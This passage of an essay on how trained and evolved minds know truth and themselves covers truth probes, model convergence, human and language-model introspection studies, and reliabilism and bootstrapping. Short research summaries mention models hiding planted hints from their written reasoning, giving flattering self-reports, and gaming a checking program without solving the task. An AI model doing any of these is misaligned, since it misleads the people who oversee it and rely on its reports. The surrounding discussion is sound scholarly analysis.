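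The direction might instead mark what people usually say, because people write true statements more often than most false ones. A fair test therefore has to include common misconceptions, which are false but often repeated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry about claims that networks share a picture of reality, since some internal activity may correlate with a property without representing it. Even a direction that matched the truth might have no effect on what the model writes, just as a pendulum network could encode the pendulum's energy without using it.

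Sycophancy may change what a language model represents internally as well as what it outputs. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joswin and others in which the correct answer was harder to read from a model's hidden layers when a claim came from a more authoritative source. If deference affected only the output, a probe should still have found the correct answer in those layers.

### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

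Another possible sign of truth is agreement between models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process text or images. The evidence was that more capable models had more similar internal representations.

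Some of that similarity came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. To correct for this, they randomly shuffled which item in one model was matched with which item in another. Any similarity that remained was due to chance, and they compared the real score with it.

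After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still matched on which items are close neighbours, even when a text model was compared with an image model. For example, two models may both place "violin" nearest to "cello" but differ in how far apart they place the two, or in where they place either one in relation to "volcano".

This more limited agreement is still some evidence that the models have picked up real features of the world, especially when one learned from text and the other from pictures. But their agreement is not independent confirmation if they learned from much the same material. Dalla Riva's theorem implies that two models with the lowest possible loss on the same text, and the simplest encodings that achieve it, will merge exactly the same states, whether or not the text is accurate. If most of the text said that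 bats are blind, both models would learn to expect that claim, and their agreement would not be evidence that it is true.

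## What trained and evolved minds know about their own making

A language model learns from text about language models, so it can output a correct account of how engineers adjusted its parameters until it predicted text well. But it could do this without knowing anything about itself in particular, just as a person can recite facts about the human liver without having felt their own.

A mind might learn about itself in three ways. A woman who is afraid of heights may have read that natural selection favoured this fear. She may notice, as a friend could, that she keeps away from the edges of balconies. And she feels the fear, which nobody else does. Philosophers call this last way privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since you can know that you are hungry without watching how you behave. But privileged access to a fear doesn't reveal where it came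 from. The woman's fear would probably feel the same whether she inherited it or developed it after a fall in childhood.

People discovered evolution from public evidence. Fossils of extinct animals resembled the living animals of the same region, and species on islands resembled those of the nearest mainland. Pigeon breeders had produced very different birds from one wild species by choosing which ones to mate. None of this evidence came from introspection, which philosophers had practiced for thousands of years without suspecting that they had evolved.

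### The reasons people give for their choices

We can't fairly expect introspection to reveal evolution, because selection acted on our ancestors long before we were born. Psychologists have tried an easier test, asking people what influenced a choice they made a few seconds earlier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

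In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, they were more likely to say Tide. On average, eight word pairs of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

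Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked what caused their own judgments or behavior, they answer by picking a plausible cause. If so, an outsider should answer just as accurately. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a woman's job application and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters had varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants estimated how each detail had affected their ratings, and observers who hadn't seen the application estimated how such details would affect people's ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation, but the observers' estimates correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers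 did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

This is a good standard, but the experiment compared averages, so a participant who knew that she cared unusually little about looks would have had almost no effect on the result. Critics also objected to some of the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-application data found evidence that people did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own sensations, feelings and plans better than observers do, but they doubted that people can observe the processes that lead to a judgement.

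*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three occasions, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of 354 swaps, and in no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included swaps that people mentioned afterwards.

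The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, which can't have influenced their choice. Others seem to have remembered something of the original, such as a smile, although the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that later interviews showed people weren't just afraid to mention that something was wrong. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

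### What models say about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied a similar standard to 12 language models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One of their nine tests of behaviour measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of a range of academic subjects. The models predicted their own rates and those of capable AI systems in general. The table shows how well each set of predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour.

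| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general. When models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, with a correlation of 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and describe that picture when asked about themselves. The main difference was that models gave more flattering answers about themselves. When they saw only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI in general.

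Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict themselves detectably better than smaller models did, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Models also made no special use of their own histories. A model shown its own results from other parts of a test made predictions with a correlation of 0.19, while a separate model given the same record reached 0.28.

Models also resemble Nisbett and Wilson's students in how they explain particular answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in questions. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

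### Habits that nobody described

Some models have nevertheless described habits that they could not have learned about from general text. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on examples that displayed particular behaviours, such as writing insecure code, but did not describe them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that the trained models could then produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

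In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model's behaviour toxic in general, and then trained it to behave well again. The model rated itself as more harmful after the first round of training than before, and as less harmful after the second.

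Text about AI can't explain these shifts, because the model had been trained on the same text about AI throughout. The model can't have inferred them from its own output either, because the researchers gave it no examples of its behaviour. But the model may not have examined itself at all. Training that makes a model toxic may also directly make it more likely to produce toxic statements about itself.

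*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence that a tiny addition to a model's parameters, or one fixed pattern added to its internal values, can produce both a habit and the ability to describe it. A description that arises this way still varies with what the model actually does, at least for a while. If developers then rewarded the model for saying that the code it writes is safe, they might change the description without changing the code.

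A model can describe its behavior accurately without identifying what in its training produced it. Insecure code might come from insecure examples, or from users who preferred short programs and didn't check them. An accurate report that the code is insecure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A model with privileged access should be able to predict its own answers better than an equally well-informed outsider can. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' answers. The first models predicted their own answers better than the others did, and adjusted their predictions when further training changed their behaviour.

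This design gives the outsider the same record, so the advantage must come from something else. It need not be introspection in any strong sense, because, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a model could work through the question as usual and report on the result. Asked whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel, it could solve the riddle and look at the first letter. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* also raises the possibility that differences in training data or inductive bias make a model easier for itself to predict than for another model.

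That study tested for privileged access in models that had not been specially trained to predict themselves. Researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, and they can also measure the probability it assigns to the sentence. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its judgements should match them better than they match another model's, but the study found no such difference.

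Another apparent success turned out to depend on evidence that an outsider could also see. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words. But the model had just written a sentence and could have inferred the temperature from that, since high temperatures tend to produce odd sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later study in which models were no better at estimating their own temperature than another model's.

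*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, concludes from a new set of tests that frontier models do have privileged access to how they choose their outputs, and that they acquire it without specific training. This may be compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results. They suggest that a model computes the answer to a single question when it processes that question, so its activity contains something it can report. A tendency to give in to 30 per cent of objections exists only across many conversations, and a single computation does not have to represent it.

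### Injected thoughts

Researchers can test access to internal states more directly by changing a state and seeing whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked a model about a word such as "dust" and recorded its activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. He then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

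To count as a success, a response had to be coherent, report an injected thought and identify it. The report had to come before any mention of the word, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from what it had written. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether injections just made the model more likely to say yes, by repeating them during unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. It didn't say yes any more often.

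The model couldn't have learned from general text about AI that the word on this trial was "dust", so the experiment is good evidence that an internal state affected the report. Failures were still much more common than successes. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. He warns that details in the model's reports, such as how a thought "felt", may be invented.

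Singh and colleagues doubt that such models detect injections specifically. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, often classified these trials as injections too. When the models could choose between injection, prompt manipulation and neither, they still failed to tell the first two apart. This suggests that they detect only that something is unusual.

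The criticism may not apply fully to Claude, which outsiders can't test in the same way. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could accurately repeat a sentence and name an unrelated concept that he had injected while they read it, so they were keeping the concept separate from the text to some extent.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to notice an injection. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations.

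| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37 per cent of the time even before training, when the parameters were still random. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model can report it without any general ability to examine its own reasoning. The result also depended heavily on details such as the layer. When the researchers made the alteration at the seventh layer instead of the first, the released model's score fell to 37.7 per cent.

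### When self-knowledge improves the score

Selection and training can favour a true belief about themselves only if it improves reproductive success or the training score, which helps to explain these results. An ancestor who knew how far she could jump had an advantage over one who didn't, but it is hard to see what she would have gained from knowing that natural selection had shaped her legs. Similarly, a parent's love helps a child survive whether or not the parent knows why such love evolved.

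Pretraining does little to teach a model about itself in particular. On Dalla Riva's account of prediction, a model can ignore a distinction without predicting any worse if the distinction makes no difference to the text. People wrote most of a model's training text before that model existed, so facts about the model rarely make a difference to it. Knowledge of AI in general does help a model predict text about AI, which is what Blandfort and Pawar found. A model's confidence in its own answers is an exception, because misplaced confidence makes its predictions worse. Where people reward a model for agreeable answers, a flattering description of itself may score better than an accurate one.

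Other self-knowledge can develop as a by-product. Nobody altered OLMo's activations during pretraining or rewarded it for detecting alterations, yet its accuracy on questions about them rose from chance to 90%. Presumably it learned to answer questions using information from earlier in a text, and the alterations left traces it could use in the same way. Similarly, people evolved to reason about animals, weather and one another, and used the same abilities to work out that they had evolved.

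Training could sometimes directly reward a model for true beliefs about one part of the training process, the scoring. For example, a model that works out what a checking program tests for may get full marks without solving the problem. Training would not necessarily reward the model for honestly reporting what it had worked out.

Developers can also reward accurate self-description, but this training can change the behaviour being described, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to 40 per cent of objections and learns to report that figure, but the same training reduces the rate to 30 per cent. The reported figure is then out of date. The models also got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they were trained on, but this did little to help them predict other kinds.

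Outside evidence avoids this problem because researchers can measure the model again after each change. It may also be much more complete than the evidence about how human minds evolved. Most of our ancestors left no trace, whereas developers can keep every training example and save the parameters at many stages. A model that could search those records might learn more about its own making than people will ever know about theirs, though anyone else who searched them could learn as much about the model.

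## Reliabilism and the fuel gauge: can a faculty vouch for itself?

A model that searched the full record of its training would have to interpret that record with abilities that training gave it. People face the same difficulty when they study evolution with evolved brains. Reliabilism makes the difficulty less serious, because it requires only that the process behind a belief be reliable, not that anyone prove the process reliable.

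The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reached this view by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Goldman proposed that this difference makes beliefs justified or unjustified. It also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses one far off, because close looks produce fewer mistakes.

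Reasoning needs a slightly different standard, since even valid reasoning can reach a false conclusion from false premises. Goldman requires reasoning only to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. The premises must be justified too, so whether a belief is justified depends on its whole history.

The believer needn't know that history. People often forget the evidence that first convinced them of something, and Goldman thinks their belief can be justified even if they can no longer defend it. He says the same of animals and young children, who have no opinions about where their beliefs come from. If selection made our ancestors' eyesight reliable, their beliefs about cliffs were justified long before anyone had heard of selection. Philosophers call such views externalist because they let justification depend on facts the believer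 may not know.

Goldman did not think reliability was always enough to justify a belief. He imagines a man, Jones, whose parents tell him a convincing but false story that he had amnesia at seven and later developed false memories of that period. Jones ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman judges these beliefs unjustified, because Jones had good evidence against them and should have used it. Reliabilism alone therefore doesn't refute Plantinga's argument. If evolution gave us a strong reason to distrust our minds, our beliefs would be unjustified, as Jones's are, even if our minds worked perfectly.

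### Which process?

Every belief can be said to come from many different processes, depending on how broadly one describes the way it was formed. This is the generality problem. Goldman saw that a process described so narrowly that it happens only once will be either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

Suppose a hiker at dusk sees a coiled shape on the path and believes it is a snake. She formed the belief by sight, which is usually right. She also formed it by taking a coiled shape in poor light for a snake, which may usually be wrong if selection favoured false alarms over bites. Her belief looks justified under the first description of how she formed it and unjustified under the second.

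Trained systems raise the same problem. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 test questions. It gets 890 out of 900 right about capital cities, but only 10 out of 100 about the birthdays of little-known people. When it next states such a person's birthday, it is both answering a factual question, which it does with 90 per cent reliability, and stating a birthday, which it does with 10 per cent reliability.

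Goldman suggested that the relevant processes are broad ones that work on beliefs with any content. He wanted to exclude rules such as "believe whatever the Pope asserts", which he thought would not justify anyone's beliefs even if the Pope were infallible. But this restriction would also stop us from separating questions about birthdays from questions about capitals, as a user of the model needs to do. Specifying a subject and an environment narrows the choice of process but doesn't settle it, since "birthdays" and "birthdays of obscure mathematicians" are both subjects. In practice, it seems best to use the narrowest description that covers enough past cases to estimate reliability. This is advice about evidence, though, and a reliabilist still needs to say which process determines whether a belief is justified.

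### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published another objection, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out as a counterexample to reliabilism. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable. She has never checked it, and has no reason to believe either that it is reliable or that it isn't. She then reasons as follows:

1. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. The gauge is reliable, so this belief is justified.
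2. She also believes that the gauge reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so this belief is justified too.
3. She infers that the gauge was right on this occasion, which follows logically from the first two beliefs.
4. She does the same for ten days and concludes that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten.
5. She infers that the gauge is reliable.

Every step seems justified under simple reliabilism. But Roxanne has never looked in the tank, and she would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Titelbaum objects that it is a "no-lose" investigation, which could support the claim being tested but could never count against it.

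Roxanne's mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. Barnett (2013) argues in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* that anyone who accepts the first step will struggle to reject the others. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly stay undecided about whether the gauge is right. And if she is justified in believing that it has been right all ten times, it would be odd for her to doubt that it works.

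Barnett therefore rejects the first step. He thinks we may trust an outside source, such as a gauge or another person, only if we already have some reason to believe it is reliable. A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose Roxanne gives the gauge a 50 per cent chance of working, and that a broken gauge is right half the time. The chance that all ten readings are right is then

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1,024

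or about 50.05 per cent. She can't be confident of the perfect record at step 4 unless she was already confident that the gauge worked.

This explains the mistake, but it gives up the simple reliabilist claim that the gauge's actual reliability is enough. Reliabilists might reply that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, because someone who uses it will conclude that a gauge is reliable whether it works or not. But this reply brings back the generality problem, because two descriptions fit what Roxanne did. "Bootstrapping with a gauge" is unreliable if many gauges are broken, while "bootstrapping with a reliable gauge" always reaches the right answer.

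Other philosophers have tried to repair the theory with less drastic changes. Douven and Kelp's *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to block the objection, and that banning it would go too far. Becker's *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* (2013) blames the problem on an overly crude idea of what "reliable" means. Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback* (2012) examines the arguments of philosophers who accept that Roxanne gains knowledge, and finds them inadequate.

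### Goldfinches and red tables

The philosopher Stewart Cohen showed that the same thing can happen in a single step, without a gauge. In an example quoted in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, his son accepts that a table is red, not white under red lights, but is curious how his father knows. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red lights shining on it. The reasoning is valid, but a white table under red lights would also look red, and Cohen would have given the same answer.

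Cohen poses a dilemma about whether we must know that our senses are reliable before they can give us knowledge. If we must, we can never begin, because we learn about our senses partly by using them. If we don't have to, we seem able to prove their reliability far too easily.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, shows how hard it is to check the senses without using them. Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I could check by looking for myself, but then I would be relying on sight. A camera would help only if somebody looked at the photograph. Even if ecologists could calculate where every goldfinch must be, as astronomers calculated the position of Neptune, their theory would rest on earlier observations. Arguing that the senses must be reliable because they let us predict and control events doesn't avoid the problem either, since we find out whether a prediction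 came true by looking.

Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic. Arguing for their reliability is then epistemically circular, which is less obvious than ordinary circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. For example, a list of occasions when people's eyes were right doesn't include the claim that eyes are generally reliable, but whoever compiles it has to trust their eyes.

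*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* reports that Alston thought epistemically circular arguments could still justify their conclusions, but contends that this view has more serious drawbacks than he realized. Alston saw some value in the support these arguments give because, as Internet Infidels explains in a discussion of his work, perception at least leads to successful prediction when judged by perception, and not every practice of forming beliefs can support itself this way. Astrology, for example, would have such support if astrologers could see their forecasts coming true.

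### What a dipstick adds

Bayes' rule shows what Roxanne is missing. Let her start with a 50 per cent chance that the gauge works. When she compares the gauge with a belief that she took from the gauge, the two are certain to agree whether it works or not. After any number of such agreements, the probability that it works is

(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

Now suppose she measures the fuel with an accurate dipstick. A working gauge will always agree with it, and a broken one will agree half the time, by chance. The probability that a broken gauge agrees five times running is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If she sees five agreements, the probability that the gauge works is

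(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/32) = 32/33

or about 97 per cent. A single disagreement would have shown that the gauge was broken. She does have to choose her occasions sensibly, since a gauge stuck on "full" would pass every test if she made them all just after filling up.

The result also depends on the 50 per cent she started with, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to choose that number. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Beddor (2026) argues in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that reliabilism can help to solve it. Presumably a starting probability would then be reasonable if it came from a process that tends to produce accurate ones, whether or not the person could show that the process does so.

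### Checks with a common origin

Roxanne reads the dipstick with the same eyes that read the gauge, and natural selection shaped both her eyes and any other faculty she might use to check them. To see how much a common origin matters, suppose the same workshop made the gauge and the dipstick. In a fifth of the cases where the gauge is faulty, the workshop used the wrong tank size for both, so both always give the same wrong reading. In the other four-fifths, the gauge agrees with the dipstick half the time, as before.

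The chance of five agreements with a faulty gauge is now 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/32 = 0.225, and the probability that the gauge works rises only to 1/1.225, or about 82 per cent. Further agreements hardly help. If s is the share of faults that affect both instruments alike, the probability can never rise above

1 ÷ (1 + s)

which here is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. When Roxanne compares the gauge with itself, every fault is common to both sides, so s is 1 and the limit is 1/2. When the dipstick shares none of the gauge's faults, s is 0 and enough agreements can bring her as close to certainty as she likes. To get past 83 per cent, she needs a check that doesn't depend on the workshop's idea of the tank, such as pouring in fuel from a measured can.

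A check is independent if it would not make the same mistake as the faculty it checks. Sight and touch both come from natural selection, but a stick that looks bent in water feels straight, so touch can correct sight. Darkness makes people misjudge things by sight but has little effect on touch. A common origin is a reason to look for common errors, but it doesn't show that there are any.

There is often more reason to expect shared errors in networks, because their training texts overlap. Engineers can check a network by training a second model on different data or by writing a checking program that involves no training, whereas nobody can arrange a second evolution to check human faculties. People are also a partly independent check on networks, since a different process shaped their senses, but they are less independent on subjects where the network learned from what people wrote. If two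 models both say bats are blind, a person who grew up believing it won't notice the mistake, but a zoologist who tests a bat's eyes will.

No check can find a fault that all our faculties share. If everything we could observe would look the same whether our faculties work or all share this fault, observation can't change the relative probabilities of the two possibilities.

### Trusting a network's output

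In 2018 the philosopher Juan Manuel Durán, with Nico Formanek, proposed computational reliabilism, an account of why scientists may trust simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They suggested four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and fits the relevant measurements, tests of whether its results hold when its assumptions change, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

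Durán and Karin Jongsma extended this to medical AI in 2021. They argued that doctors can be justified in believing a system's results even if they can't see how it reached them, but that justified belief isn't enough to justify acting on those results, because ethical questions remain.

This is reasonable as far as it goes, since few doctors could explain in detail how a blood test works either. It also avoids an objection that Laurence BonJour raised against Goldman's theory in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes BonJour's example of Norman, who has perfect clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else could have it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, although the process behind it is reliable. A doctor who accepted a network's diagnoses while knowing nothing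 about its record would be rather like Norman, but Durán's four sources give doctors the kind of evidence he lacks.

But that evidence raises the generality problem again. A network may have an excellent record on chest X-rays overall but a poor one on those from portable machines, and a doctor who can't see how it works may not know that the machine matters. As with the Occam bound, a network can have a low average error and still be wrong about every case of some rare kind. The four sources may also share faults. If the experts' confidence comes mainly from the system's past successes, their opinion adds little to the record.

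### The counter-inductivist

All of these checks assume that what has worked before will probably work again. Imagine a man who instead predicts that whatever has usually happened won't happen next, as Law's starving hominid did. His rule has failed ten times out of ten.

A standard formula, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of success next time as

(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

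After ten failures and no successes, Laplace's formula gives the counter-inductivist's rule a 1/12 chance of working next time, or about 8 per cent. The counter-inductivist counts failures where Laplace counted successes, and gets 11/12, or about 92 per cent. By his own standards, ten failures are excellent evidence that his rule will work next time. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines such beings answering "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep using a method that never works.

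People defend induction by saying that it has worked before, which is itself an inductive argument. Someone who reasons by a different rule may also be able to use that rule to defend it. If such a defence were enough to justify a rule, both rules would be justified. So any defence of our own reasoning ought to explain what is wrong with the other person's.

Externalists answer that in a world like ours, induction mostly leads to truth and counter-induction mostly leads to error, so our beliefs are justified and the counter-inductivist's are not, however similar the two arguments look. On this view, a circular argument for the reliability of our faculties is harmless if they are reliable, but useless otherwise. Lemos argues similarly that we do know things, so our faculties must be reliable, and there must therefore be some Darwinian explanation of how they became reliable.

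This is probably the right account of the difference between us and the counter-inductivist, but it can't help anyone find out which they are, because he could also begin from the premise that he knows things. Some critics add that externalism is too harsh on people who are merely unlucky. If a deceiving demon gave people experiences exactly like ours, their perceptual beliefs would be mostly false. Under simple reliabilism, those beliefs would be unjustified, even if these people had reasoned as carefully as we have.

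The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever putting into dry dock. Quine often used this image. He saw no point in looking for a foundation outside science, because we can replace any belief, but only while relying on others. For example, people once thought that things move only while something pushes them, and they corrected this idea by trusting other observations and arguments.

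Neurath compared revising our beliefs to repairing a ship at sea. A counter-inductivist, who expects past patterns to reverse, also revises his beliefs this way, but he does it badly because he takes a plank's leaking as evidence that it will hold. Neurath's image therefore works only for people whose sense of what needs repair is already fairly good. Quine credited natural selection with making ours good enough, but that is itself one of the beliefs we would have to use this sense to assess.

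Yudkowsky accepts this. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question and looks for evidence on both sides. Selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a reason for doubt. But it would also have quickly eliminated brains that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before. He knows he is using his brain to assess this evidence, and asks what else he could use. He would keep examining every assumption, including the ones he is using, and change any that seemed wrong.

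He distinguishes this from trusting a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing about how the words got there would make them match the facts about helium. Natural selection gives at least a plausible account of how brains came to match some facts about the world. This is a good distinction, but we draw it using what we have learned, mostly by induction, about paper and evolution. The counter-inductivist's rule will also pass when he examines it with all the reasoning he has.

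An example of Barnett's helps to show how much we learn when a faculty passes its own test. Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He meets a stranger and asks whether he is a knight. Suppose the three types are equally common. Knights and knaves will both say yes, and fools will say yes half the time. If the stranger says yes, the chance that he is a fool falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and the chances that he is a knight or a knave each rise to 2/5. Raymond has learned something, but he should still expect only half of the stranger's answers to be right.

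Induction and counter-induction each support their own use, just as a knight who always tells the truth and a knave who always lies will both claim to be honest. When a rule supports its own use, that is some evidence that it isn't random, but a rule that is nearly always wrong may support itself just as strongly. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him, and he said that using reasoning to defend reason was no better.

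We need some reason to trust a gauge or a stranger before we rely on them, but Barnett suggests that we may be entitled to use our own faculties without one. If so, we may also use our faculties to check themselves. However, the counter-inductivist would be just as entitled to start from his own way of reasoning, and every failure would make him more confident in it. Even if Barnett is right, people who consult a language model would still need evidence that it is reliable, because it is an outside source for them.
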